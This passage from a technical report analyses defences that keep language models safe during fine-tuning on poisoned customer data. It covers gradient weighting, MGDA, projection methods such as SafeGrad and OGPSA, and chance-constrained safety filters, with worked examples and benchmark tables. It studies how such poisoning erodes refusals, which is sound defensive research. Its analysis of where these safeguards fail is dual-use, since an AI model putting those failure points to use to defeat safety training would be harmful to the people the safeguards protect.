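| 100% | no task data | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

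Safety improved steadily with ρ, while the medical score peaked at ρ = 1 and then fell by a little over one point. For Llama, even at ρ = 3, the share of safe answers was ten points lower than with safety data alone. This would be expected if the unsafe task examples were still training the model toward unsafe answers.

The small loss in medical ability probably will not carry over to most fine-tuning jobs. The safety set consisted of about 45,000 good medical answers, so it taught the task as well as safety. A safety set of a hundred refusals of bomb-making requests would not teach a model to label film reviews. The results also come from one random seed, and the differences in medical score are small.

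Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100 in SafeGrad. The harmful score fell only from 4.4% to 3.4%, with little improvement above ρ = 10, and task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. These results don't show that a weighted sum without projection is equally insensitive to ρ, because projection removed the conflicting part of the task gradient before the addition at every value of ρ.

More surprisingly, the model still learned its task at ρ = 100. One likely reason is that SafeGrad uses a KL safety loss, whose gradient is close to zero near the reference model and can stay small even when multiplied by 100. SST-2 is also an easy task, so the model may reach high accuracy even if a large ρ prevents some learning.

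### Setting the weight automatically

Finding a good fixed ρ by trial and error takes a full fine-tuning run for each value, and the best value may change during training as the gradients change length. Some methods therefore recompute the weight at every step. A primal-dual method raises ρ while the safety loss is above a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes the weights from the gradients alone, using a simple formula when there are two losses. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted MGDA to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*.

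MGDA considers every average d = αg + (1 − α)s with α between 0 and 1, and picks the shortest. Setting the derivative of ‖d‖² with respect to α to zero gives

α = (‖s‖² − g · s) / ‖g − s‖²,

which the algorithm replaces with 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Geometrically, d runs from the origin to the nearest point on the line segment between the tips of g and s. When that point lies inside the segment, d is perpendicular to g − s, and so

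d · g = d · s = ‖d‖².

A small step along −d therefore lowers both losses, and by the same amount. If d is zero, no small step can lower both, and the algorithm stops. Since only the direction matters here, MGDA is a weighted sum with

ρ = (1 − α)/α = (‖g‖² − g · s) / (‖s‖² − g · s).

This rule's weakness is that it favours the shorter gradient. Suppose that g has length 10, s has length 1 and the cosine is −0.05. Then α is 0.015 and ρ is 67, so the update consists mostly of the safety gradient, although the safety loss can't fall much further. This is a serious problem in fine-tuning, where the model starts out safe. With a KL safety loss, s is exactly zero at the first step, so d is also zero and the weights never change.

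Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, show a similar failure in a two-variable example where both losses have the same minimum. Plain MGDA stalled once it had nearly minimised one loss, while equal fixed weights reached the shared minimum in 1,201 steps. A common fix is to scale both gradients to length 1 before finding the shortest average. With two gradients, α is then always ½, and the update is g/‖g‖ + s/‖s‖. This is a weighted sum with ρ = ‖g‖/‖s‖, which meets the condition for lowering the safety loss at any cosine above −1. In the example, the scaled version reached the minimum in 319 steps. A drawback for fine-tuning is that a tiny safety gradient, which may be mostly noise, influences the update as much as a large task gradient does.

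Vári-Kakas and colleagues instead divide each gradient by its loss when they compute the weights, then apply those weights to the original gradients. This took 265 steps, but it no longer guarantees that both losses fall. Suppose the task gradient is three times as long as the safety gradient, the safety loss is a tenth of the task loss, and the cosine between the two gradients is −0.05. The rule then gives ρ = 0.10, and the safety loss rises.

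On real language models, automatic weights had only a slight advantage over fixed weights. Gemma-2-2B was trained on four objectives, including helpfulness and honesty but not refusal of harmful requests. Its answers beat the reference answers on helpfulness 56.5% of the time with automatic weights and 56.3% with equal weights. This is weak evidence that automatic weights would do much for safety in fine-tuning, and none of these comparisons tested them against a well-chosen ρ in that setting.

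Automatic weighting also takes more computation than a fixed ρ. MGDA needs the lengths of g and s and their inner product, so the trainer has to compute the two gradients separately. Sener and Koltun's shortcut needs only one backward pass, but it relies on a network with a shared body and a separate output section for each task, whereas a chat model uses the same weights for every task.

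## Removing the conflicting part of the task gradient by projection

Under a weighted sum, the safety loss rises whenever the task gradient g is long enough to outweigh the safety gradient s. Projection prevents this by subtracting the part of g that opposes s. The remainder is perpendicular to s, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged, however long the remainder is.

### Origins in continual and multi-task learning

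The idea comes from continual learning, which aims to train one network on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored a few examples from each past task and tried to keep the loss on them from rising. At every step, their method (GEM) uses the stored examples to compute a gradient for each past task, then checks its inner product with the new task's gradient. If any inner product is negative, GEM replaces the new task's gradient with the nearest one that has no negative inner product with any past task's gradient. On 20 tasks of recognising rotated digits, with five passes over each task's data, ordinary training ended at an average accuracy of 43%, while GEM reached 89%, as high as training on all the tasks shuffled together.

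GEM becomes slow as tasks accumulate, because it needs a gradient for each of them and then has to solve a small optimisation problem. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, pooled the stored examples and computed a single gradient from a random batch of them. If s stands for that gradient, the problem becomes

minimise ½‖g′ − g‖² subject to g′ · s ≥ 0.

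If g · s is already zero or positive, the answer is g itself. Otherwise it is

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s.

SafeGrad uses this formula with the safety gradient as s. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that A-GEM's shortcut protects past tasks only on average, whereas GEM protects each one separately. A safety gradient averaged over all harmful prompts has the same weakness. Giving each kind of request its own constraint, as GEM would, takes one more gradient per kind.

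In multi-task learning, no task has priority over the others. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, therefore correct both gradients when two tasks conflict. Their method, PCGrad, projects each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other. They point out that a small step along the average of two conflicting gradients still lowers the total loss, so conflict alone is not harmful. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss has high curvature. In safety fine-tuning, the gradients can easily differ this much in length, because the safety gradient tends to be short.

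With three or more tasks, PCGrad's result depends on the order of the projections, which is random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. This criticism does not apply to the one-sided version, which makes the smallest change to g that stops it from opposing s.

### SafeGrad's algorithm

SafeGrad, from Yi and colleagues, keeps two copies of the model, one in training with weights θ and one frozen as a reference with weights θ₀. Each training step has five parts.

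1. Draw a batch of the customer's data and compute the task gradient g.
2. Draw a batch from the safety set and compute the safety gradient s. The safety loss is the divergence KL(P_θ₀ ‖ P_θ), averaged over the safety prompts. Both copies run a forward pass, but only the one in training needs a backward pass.
3. Compute g · s. If it is negative, replace g with g′ from the formula above. If not, set g′ = g.
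4. Combine the two gradients into d = g′ + ρs.
5. Update the weights: θ ← θ − ηd.

The default weight ρ is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.00001. The experiments used AdamW for the last part and trained only LoRA matrices.

When the gradients conflict, g′ · s is zero, so a plain gradient step changes the safety loss, to first order, by

−η(g′ · s + ρ‖s‖²) = −ηρ‖s‖².

The length of the task gradient has dropped out, so SafeGrad does not have the weighted sum's limit on how long g can be.

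The task loss has no matching guarantee, because SafeGrad adds s without correcting it. The task loss falls only if

‖g‖ / ‖s‖ > ρ|cos| / (1 − cos²).

At a cosine of −0.05 and ρ = 1, this fails only when the safety gradient is about 20 times as long as the task gradient.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, a task gradient g = (3, −4), a safety gradient s = (1, 2) and ρ = 0.5. The inner product is 3 − 8 = −5, so the gradients conflict. Their cosine is −0.45, far more negative than the cosines Yi and colleagues measured.

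The weighted sum is (3, −4) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (3.5, −3). Its inner product with s is 3.5 − 6 = −2.5, so a small step raises the safety loss.

SafeGrad first computes g · s / ‖s‖² = −5/5 = −1. Subtracting −1 times s from g gives g′ = (4, −2), which is perpendicular to s. Adding 0.5s gives a final gradient of (4.5, −1). Its inner product with s is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the safety loss now falls.

To first order, each loss falls by the learning rate times the number in the table. A negative number means the loss rises.

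| Update | Final gradient | Fall in safety loss | Fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (3, −4) | −5 | 25 |
| Weighted sum | (3.5, −3) | −2.5 | 22.5 |
| Projection without adding ρs | (4, −2) | 0 | 20 |
| SafeGrad | (4.5, −1) | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| PCGrad, with the corrected s times 0.5 | (4.8, −1.4) | 2 | 20 |

SafeGrad makes 30% less progress on the task than undefended training. If the task and safety gradients had equal length and a cosine of −0.05, it would make about 5% less, almost entirely because of the added safety gradient rather than the projection.

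### Projection as a changing safety weight

SafeGrad's final gradient in the example, (4.5, −1), is also equal to g + 1.5s. A weighted sum with ρ = 1.5 would have produced exactly the same step. In general, when the gradients conflict,

g′ + ρs = g + (ρ + |g · s| / ‖s‖²) s,

so one-sided projection is a weighted sum that chooses a new safety weight at every step. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, wrote GEM and A-GEM in this form. They objected that both methods always give the current task a weight of 1, however well the model has already learned it, and they got better results on image-recognition tasks with weights that also depend on the two losses.

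The extra weight equals |cos| × ‖g‖/‖s‖. It is largest when the safety gradient is short compared with the task gradient, which is when a fixed ρ gives too little protection.

By the same formula, projection makes hardly any difference when the cosine is −0.05 and the gradients are equally long, since it raises the safety weight only from 1 to 1.05. If the task gradient is 100 times as long as the safety gradient, the weight rises to 6 at the same cosine. Without the gradient lengths, the measured cosines are not enough to determine how strongly SafeGrad intervened.

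A weighted sum of the two gradients could produce any update that projection does. The advantage of projection is that it sets the weight automatically at each step. A constant weight would have to be high enough for the step with the worst conflict, so it might give similar safety but would also slow task learning at steps where the gradients barely conflict.

### Choosing which gradient to correct

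SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient, which gives safety priority. NeuronGuard, from Gao and colleagues, trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests even if it loses its main safety neurons. When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, removes the part that opposes the other, and adds the two with equal weight. The random choice is meant to avoid systematically favoring either objective. That makes sense for Gao and colleagues' problem, in which the customer's data is not poisoned and the attack comes after fine-tuning.

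In the worked example with ρ = 1, correcting the task gradient gives an update of (5, 0), and the safety loss falls by 5 times the learning rate. Correcting the safety gradient instead gives (4.6, −2.8), and the safety loss rises by the learning rate. The choice between them is random, so at about half of the conflicting steps the task gradient is left uncorrected, and the update protects refusals slightly less than a plain sum would. When the cosine between the gradients is −0.05, the safety loss falls on average over the random choice as long as the task gradient is less than about 40 times as long as the safety gradient, compared with 20 times for a plain sum.

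Gao and colleagues correct only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. In this example, correcting both would give a longer update (5.7, compared with 5.0 or 5.4 for correcting one) because the two gradients no longer cancel each other. Correcting both also lowers both losses at every small step. NeuronGuard brought attack success close to zero on three models, but that result also depends on its unusual safety loss, so it is not evidence for choosing at random which gradient to correct.

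Projection can also protect a model's general abilities from safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, start with chat models and train them further on safety data, which tends to make them worse at other things. Their method, OGPSA, computes a reference gradient from each of a few small sets of general data, typically one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with 200 examples each. It turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and removes all of them from the safety gradient:

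s′ = s − U(Uᵀs).

Among all directions perpendicular to the reference gradients, OGPSA's update direction lowers the safety loss fastest. Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes the safety gradient's components along the reference gradients even when they would have improved the model's general abilities.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised safety training. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, SimpleQA measures factual knowledge, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

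| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Safety data | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| Safety data mixed with 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 26.6 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
| Safety data with OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.6 | 63.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gains and nearly all of the instruction-following ability that ordinary safety training lost. The score on AdvGLUE, which tests robustness to altered text, still fell from 77.6 to 69.7, about as much as it did without projection. Training with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for safety data alone and 4 hours 5 minutes when general data was mixed in.

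Projection protected mainly what the reference data covered. In runs with direct preference optimisation, the SimpleQA score was 1.9 with a single direction from helpfulness data and 3.2 with one from truthfulness data. The directions also go out of date. The model scored 3.4 on SimpleQA when Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps, but 1.5, no better than without projection, when they computed them only once. These results suggest that a narrow safety set or outdated safety directions would leave some refusals unprotected.

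In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar projection to safety training by reinforcement learning.

### Where the first-order guarantee fails

SafeGrad's guarantee assumes very small steps, exact gradients and an optimiser that steps straight along the final gradient, but real training meets none of these conditions.

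With steps of ordinary size, curvature can raise the safety loss even when the projection is perfect. In the earlier example of a loss with circular contours, projection alone would allow all thousand steps, which together added 5 to the loss. SafeGrad also adds a multiple of the safety gradient, ρs, which pulls the weights back towards the centre. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.01, this pull balances the outward drift when the loss is about 0.25, and the loss stays there. A-GEM only projects, so it does not limit the damage from curvature.

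Batch noise also weakens the projection. SafeGrad removes the part of g that lies along the measured safety gradient, which comes from a handful of prompts and points partly in a random direction. If only a tenth of the measured gradient's squared length is signal, and the noise is unrelated to g, projection removes only about a tenth of the true conflict. Noise affects the added term ρs less, because it averages out over many steps. The problem may be mild in practice, because *Safety at One Shot* found that a single safety example gives nearly the same gradient as a whole batch.

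Yi and colleagues plot the cosine between the task and safety gradients after projection, and it is exactly zero whenever the two conflict. The formula guarantees this for the safety batch used in the projection, so measuring the cosine against a second batch of safety prompts would be a better test. Entesari and Fazlyab, whose method also corrects the task gradient, note that their guarantee holds only for exact gradients and that batch noise can break it.

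AdamW causes a further problem because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. In the worked example, SafeGrad's final gradient is (4.5, −1). If past gradients for the second weight were small, AdamW might triple that entry relative to the first. The step would then follow (4.5, −3), whose inner product with s is −1.5, and the safety loss would rise. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives a bound on this effect for another use of projection. The more unevenly the optimiser scales the entries, the more of the removed direction can reappear in the step.

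Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured how much of the removed component returns after AdamW rescales the gradient. They train models to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and they project the gradients of those prompts away from ten directions associated with refusal. On three older models, between 3.6% and 4.7% of the gradient's length lay in those directions after rescaling. Without projection, the figure would have been about 30%, so most of the correction survived.

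This is less reassuring for SafeGrad, which removes a much smaller part of the task gradient, only 5% of its length at a cosine of −0.05. If the 4% that returned were spread evenly over the ten directions, each would receive about 1.3%, or a quarter of what SafeGrad removed. The returned part could also point either way, so at some steps it would help safety. Nobody has published this measurement for a task gradient projected against a single safety gradient.

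Chen and colleagues also leave out momentum, AdamW's running average of recent gradients. With the usual settings, the current gradient makes up only a tenth of that average. The rest comes from earlier steps, where SafeGrad either projected against other safety batches at slightly different weights or found no conflict and did not project. If the safety direction changes from step to step, the average can oppose the current safety gradient even though the newest gradient does not. Yu and colleagues also pass the corrected gradient to the optimiser, for the convenience of using PCGrad with Adam or momentum. A trainer could avoid both problems by projecting AdamW's update after the rescaling and averaging, just before applying it to the weights. GEM's original experiments avoided them by using plain gradient descent.

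### The KL safety loss

SafeGrad's safety gradient is zero at the first step, as it is for any KL loss against the reference model. *FAdam* (2024) derives this for the form of the divergence that SafeGrad uses, and *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives it for the reverse form. SafeGrad therefore detects no conflict and takes an ordinary task step, which raises the safety loss by roughly ½η²gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix. This increase is second-order, so SafeGrad's first-order guarantee does not prevent it.

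One step at a small learning rate does little damage, and the method can respond from the second step on. Suppose the model's answers to harmful prompts are sensitive to only one direction in weight space, along which the task gradient has component a and F has the value λ. A plain first step moves the model by −ηa along that direction, which produces a safety gradient of −ηλa. If the next task gradient has the same component, projection removes it completely. Adding the safety gradient with a weight of 1/(ηλ) would have the same effect, and this weight is 100 if ηλ is 0.01.

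So combining a KL loss with projection can keep the model very close to its starting behaviour on the safety prompts, even at ρ = 1. This may help explain why raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 changed SafeGrad's harmful score so little. The protection is less complete when there are many sensitive directions, because each step blocks only one combination of them, which depends on how far the model has already drifted.

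Yi and colleagues compared the KL loss with cross-entropy on fixed refusals, keeping the projection in both. They used Gemma-3-4B and the film review task, with a poison ratio of 10%. With ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with KL and 31.5% with cross-entropy. With 20 to 200 examples, KL stayed between 3.5% and 3.9%. They report that cross-entropy needed at least 100 examples to give comparable safety. But in a separate comparison at a poison ratio of 20%, cross-entropy still had a harmful score of 11.7%, against 4.4% for KL.

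They attribute the difference to the richer signal in the KL loss. Memorisation probably also contributes. If safety batches contain ten examples, like the task batches, a model with ten safety examples sees all of them at each of the 1,000 steps. It can memorise those ten refusals, and the cross-entropy and its gradient are then close to zero even if the model refuses other harmful prompts less often. A model can also reach a low KL loss on ten prompts while changing its behaviour on others, but this is harder because it has to reproduce the reference model's full distribution on those ten.

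The KL loss also teaches the model to imitate any harmful answers that the reference model gives to the safety prompts. Cross-entropy on good refusals can correct those answers, so KL is better suited to preserving safety training that already works than to repairing weak safety training.

The ablation shows that the choice of safety loss matters a lot, but Yi and colleagues did not test the KL loss in a plain weighted sum. Such a sum with a large ρ would also keep the model close to the reference model on the safety prompts, and might achieve much of SafeGrad's protection without projection.

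## Correcting the task gradient only when a safety limit would be broken

SafeGrad projects the task gradient whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient, even if the model is safer than it was when fine-tuning began. Entesari and Fazlyab instead set a limit on how much safety the model may lose, and they leave the task gradient alone until the next step would break that limit. They then make the smallest change to the gradient that keeps the model within the limit.

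### Counting damaged examples

The limit rests on a separate measurement for each safety example. For a harmful prompt xᵢ with safe answer yᵢ, the degradation is

Δᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ₀) = log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ₀) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy summed over the answer's tokens and θ₀ stands for the weights of the reference model. A positive Δᵢ means that fine-tuning has made the safe answer less likely. The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. A degradation of 0.1 nats cuts the probability of the exact answer by about 10%, and a degradation of 1 nat cuts it by 63%. Subtracting the reference model's loss means that a long or unusual answer, which has a high loss from the start, does not count as damage.

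Entesari and Fazlyab prove that average degradation can stay within a limit even when some examples degrade unacceptably. Their proof needs only two values of the degradation. Suppose the average may not exceed μ, and a degradation above τ is unacceptable. If a share α of the examples degrade by slightly more than τ and the rest not at all, the average is slightly more than ατ, so it can stay within the limit whenever ατ is below μ. The earlier case has this form, with the loss rising by 2 on 5% of the prompts but by only 0.1 on average.

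In practice, an average can hide more degradation than this, because the proof assumes that no example improves. If half the examples degrade by 2 nats and the other half improve by 2 nats, the average change is zero. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where very safe answers can offset harmful ones if the constraint limits only expected harm.

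Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the number of bad cases. Their chance constraint allows at most a share α of the n safety examples to degrade by more than τ:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1{Δᵢ(θ) > τ} ≤ α.

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. It gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count as it was. The method replaces it with a ramp that is never lower than the indicator:

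c(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max(1 + β(Δᵢ(θ) − τ), 0) − α ≤ 0.

The ramp has slope β. (The paper calls this function g, but this report uses g for the task gradient.) Any model that satisfies c(θ) ≤ 0 also satisfies the chance constraint, but the reverse is not always true.

### The safety filter

Let g be the task gradient and s the gradient of c, so that s is a safety gradient. The trainer wants a final gradient d that is as close as possible to g but does not let c rise too fast:

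minimise ½‖d − g‖² subject to s · d ≥ κc.

The constant κ, called the gain, sets how quickly the model may use up the remaining room. If g already meets the condition, the answer is d = g. Otherwise the nearest acceptable d lies on the plane s · d = κc. The shortest way from g to that plane runs along s, so d = g + λs for some number λ. Substituting this into the equation of the plane gives s · g + λ‖s‖² = κc, and solving for λ gives

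λ* = max(0, (κc − g · s) / ‖s‖²).

The maximum with zero covers the case where g needs no correction.

Before the formula was used on language models, Gong, Liu and Liu (2021) derived it in *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent* as a way to trade off any two losses. Entesari and Fazlyab take the condition on c from control theory, where engineers use similar rules to keep a robot inside a safe region. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) applies such a rule to optimisation in general.

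When the model is exactly at the limit, κc = 0 and the correction is plain projection, with λ* equal to −g · s/‖s‖² if the gradients conflict and zero if they do not. Inside the limit, c is negative, so the filter allows some conflict. Beyond the limit, c is positive, and the filter requires the safety measure to improve, even if the two gradients already agree slightly.

To first order, a plain gradient step of size η changes c to

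c(θ − ηd) ≈ c − η s · d ≤ (1 − ηκ)c.

With κ = 1/η, the right-hand side is zero, so the filter requires the linearised limit to hold after a single step, wherever the model starts. With κ = 0.1/η, a step could use up at most a tenth of the remaining room and would have to repair only a tenth of any violation. Entesari and Fazlyab use κ = 1/η, which is 100,000 at their learning rate.

The table applies the filter to the two gradients from the earlier worked example, g = (3, −4) and s = (1, 2), with η = 0.01 and κ = 100. As before, the fall in task loss is the value in the last column times the learning rate.

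| c before the step | λ* | Final gradient | c after the step, to first order | Fall in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | (3, −4) | −0.05 | 25 |
| −0.02 | 0.6 | (3.6, −2.8) | 0 | 22 |
| 0 | 1 | (4, −2) | 0 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 | (4.6, −0.8) | 0 | 17 |

### What the published settings require

The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. Read as a chance constraint, these values let 5% of the safety examples degrade by more than 0.1 nats. The constraint that the filter enforces is far stricter, as a short calculation from the paper's formula shows. With these values the ramp is

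max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0),

so c ≤ 0 means that the average of max(Δ, 0), the positive part of the degradation, may not exceed 0.05/10 = 0.005 nats. The chance constraint would accept a model in which every safety example had degraded by 0.1. That is 20 times the enforced limit. If all examples degrade equally, each safe answer may lose only 0.5% of its probability.

This calculation sums the loss over tokens, following the paper's definition. Training libraries often average over tokens instead. If the code does that, the limit is 0.005 nats per token, which is 100 times looser for a 100-token answer.

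At these settings, the method again limits an average, although improvements on some examples no longer offset damage to others. The ramp has the same slope whether an example has degraded by 0.001 nats or by 5, so both have equal weight in the safety gradient. The paper also describes an exponential version of the bound, which would give badly damaged examples more weight.

According to *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015), the ramp is the tightest convex upper bound on the indicator, provided that its slope suits the problem. With the best slope, the constraint requires that the worst 5% of examples degrade by no more than 0.1 nats on average. The fixed slope of 10 is equally good only if exactly 5% of the examples have degraded. Suppose instead that 20% have degraded by 0.03 nats each. The worst 5% then average 0.03, which is within the limit, but the positive part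 averages 0.006 over the whole set, so the filter intervenes.

Entesari and Fazlyab also varied the settings on Qwen-3.5-4B, using the film review task and a poison ratio of 50%. The model's harmful score before fine-tuning was 35.0%. The ramps in this table again follow from the formula, with α = 0.05 in every row.

| τ | β | Ramp | Limit met at the start? | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
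| 0 | 10 | max(1 + 10Δ, 0) | No | 32.3% | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 10 | max(0.9 + 10Δ, 0) | No | 31.1% | 92.5% |
| 0.05 | 10 | max(0.5 + 10Δ, 0) | No | 31.4% | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | max(10Δ, 0) | Yes | 32.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.2 | 10 | max(10Δ − 1, 0) | Yes | 35.0% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | max(0.9 + Δ, 0) | No | 30.3% | 92.5% |

In four of the six rows, the reference model already breaks the limit, because the ramp is well above 0.05 when Δ is zero. These settings therefore require the filter to make the model safer than the reference. In the last row, for instance, if all the safe answers improved equally, each would have to become about 2.3 times as likely. Only τ = 0.2 lets individual examples degrade at all before they count toward the limit, and it had the highest harmful score.

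Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the method is robust to its settings. The differences between settings are indeed small, given that the harmful score for this model and task varied by about three points between seeds in the main experiments. But this also means that a trainer can't use τ and α to choose how much safety to give up, and the ability to choose is the main attraction of a constraint.

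The large gain may explain part of this. Suppose the task gradient has length 1, the safety gradient has length 10 and their cosine is −0.05, so g · s = −0.5. With κ = 100,000, the filter leaves the task gradient unchanged until c is within 0.000005 of zero. If c is 0.05, or twice the permitted degradation, the correction is 500 times as long as the task gradient. The filter therefore works almost like a switch, taking an ordinary task step while the batch is within the limit and an almost pure safety step when it is not. This resembles Lisa's alternation between safety and task data, except that the measured damage determines when to switch.

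### Batch noise, curvature and AdamW

Batch noise weakens the filter's guarantee, as it does for projection. The trainer estimates c and s from ten safety examples drawn from a set of 5,000. If 5% of the set has degraded badly, about 60% of such batches contain none of the damaged examples. When nothing in the batch has degraded, the ramp is flat, s is zero and the filter leaves the task gradient unchanged, so it misses rare damage on most steps. But a single example that has degraded by more than 0.05 nats puts a batch of ten over the limit, so the filter reacts strongly when it does find damage.

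Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many samples a related method needs for the next step to be safe with high probability. The number rises with the count of trainable parameters and falls as the safety margin grows. Part of that margin is proportional to 1 − ηκ, which is zero at κ = 1/η. The rest comes from a quadratic term that Entesari and Fazlyab's filter lacks, so at the published gain the filter has no built-in margin for error. The calculated number may be too pessimistic, though, since ten sample runs per update were enough to keep the share of unsafe policies below 0.4% in a simulated navigation task.

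To allow for noise, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a small buffer b to c, so that the filter's target becomes c ≤ −b. This helps when the damage measured on a batch is slightly too low. Since c is an average minus α, adding b is the same as lowering α by b. In the paper's tests, values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 gave harmful scores between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend, so a modest buffer would probably change little. A buffer cannot help when a batch contains no damaged examples, because there is then no safety gradient to add. In that case, a buffer above 0.05 would still trigger a correction, and the formula would divide by zero.

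A very short safety gradient can also make the correction very large, because the correction's length is (κc − g · s)/‖s‖. This happens when the gradients of several damaged examples nearly cancel. *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) solves this for a similar formula by adding a small constant to the denominator, and proves that the resulting method converges if the batches are large enough. However, the constant weakens the correction whenever the safety gradient is short.

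Curvature can also carry a step over the limit, as with projection. To prevent this, *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) requires the direction to point inwards by an amount that grows with the square of its length, and shortens any step that would still break the limit. The paper tests this on a control problem with several agents. For a language model, checking each candidate step would take at least one more forward pass over safety examples.

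At the published settings, the ramp introduces another error. Every example starts at Δ = 0, where the ramp bends, so a linear estimate that uses the flat side's slope of zero predicts no damage from the next step, even if that step degrades half the examples.

The experiments also use AdamW, which rescales the gradient, so κ = 1/η no longer corresponds to the size of the step. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways of projecting by fine-tuning a small Qwen model with Adam, which is closely related to AdamW. Only projecting the optimiser's final update stopped the weights from moving at all in the protected directions and left the loss on other text almost unchanged. In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), models that learned a series of games forgot earlier ones when Adam received projected gradients, and projecting Adam's output solved the problem.

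The same repair would suit the safety filter. If AdamW proposes a weight change p, the smallest correction that meets the linearised limit is

p′ = p − max(0, (c + s · p) / ‖s‖²) s.

This version needs no gain because it works directly with the model's next step. It would also keep very long corrections out of AdamW's running averages. In the earlier example, one correction 500 times as long as the task gradient would add about 250 times the usual value to the average of squared gradients, making the following task steps about 16 times shorter. The correction's effect on that average fades over roughly a thousand steps, so occasional corrections could slow task learning for much of a run. Clipping long gradients, a common precaution, would reduce this slowdown.

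### What the limit leaves unmeasured

Even a perfectly enforced limit covers only the answers in the safety set. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that their set is fixed and that they score it only by cross-entropy. They suggest using a reward model to score the answers the fine-tuned model generates.

Summing the loss over a whole answer can hide damage, just as averaging over examples can. Suppose the probability of the first word of a refusal drops from 0.9 to 0.3, which adds 1.1 nats to the loss. If each of the next 100 tokens becomes 1.1% more likely, the total loss barely changes, yet the model now usually begins its reply differently. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) finds that safe behaviour depends heavily on a few such tokens. Applying the same KL penalty to every token was either too weak to protect them or so strong that it prevented the model from learning its task. The paper's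 method therefore concentrates the constraint on the safety tokens.

The results of Entesari and Fazlyab also show that cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of safety. The extra round of safety training used the same kind of safe answers that the filter later protects. Making these answers more likely raised the harmful scores of Llama and Qwen-3.5-9B (the latter from 43.4% to 54.6%) and lowered only that of Qwen-3.5-4B, from 43.0% to 35.0%.

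Another experiment started from safer reference models, trained with a defence called Antibody. The filter should have preserved their behaviour, since it measures degradation relative to whichever reference it receives. These are the harmful scores at a poison ratio of 50%:

| Model | Antibody reference | After SST-2 | After AG News | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 20.4% | 37.8% | 35.7% | 34.7% |
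| Qwen-3.5-9B | 22.4% | 44.4% | 36.4% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 54.3% |

Every score rose by at least 11 points. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that cross-entropy does not fully capture the extra safety, and that a reference model with a lower loss may need a smaller τ. The second explanation is less convincing because the limit is already so strict. More likely, the model broke the limit on examples outside the current batch, or it became less safe while the safe answers stayed almost as probable. The final degradations would show which of these happened, but the paper does not report them.

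The constraint also doesn't prevent unnecessary refusals, because it only requires safe answers to harmful prompts to stay likely. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) require the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each harmless one. They object to chance constraints because these allow arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare. Their method gives each training example its own penalty weight, which rises while that example breaks its limit, and it can relax a limit, for a penalty, when the limit is too hard to meet. In their experiments on small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. The method also doesn't rely on one batch to represent the whole safety set, since each example keeps its weight until the next time it is used.

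## What the second gradient costs in time and memory

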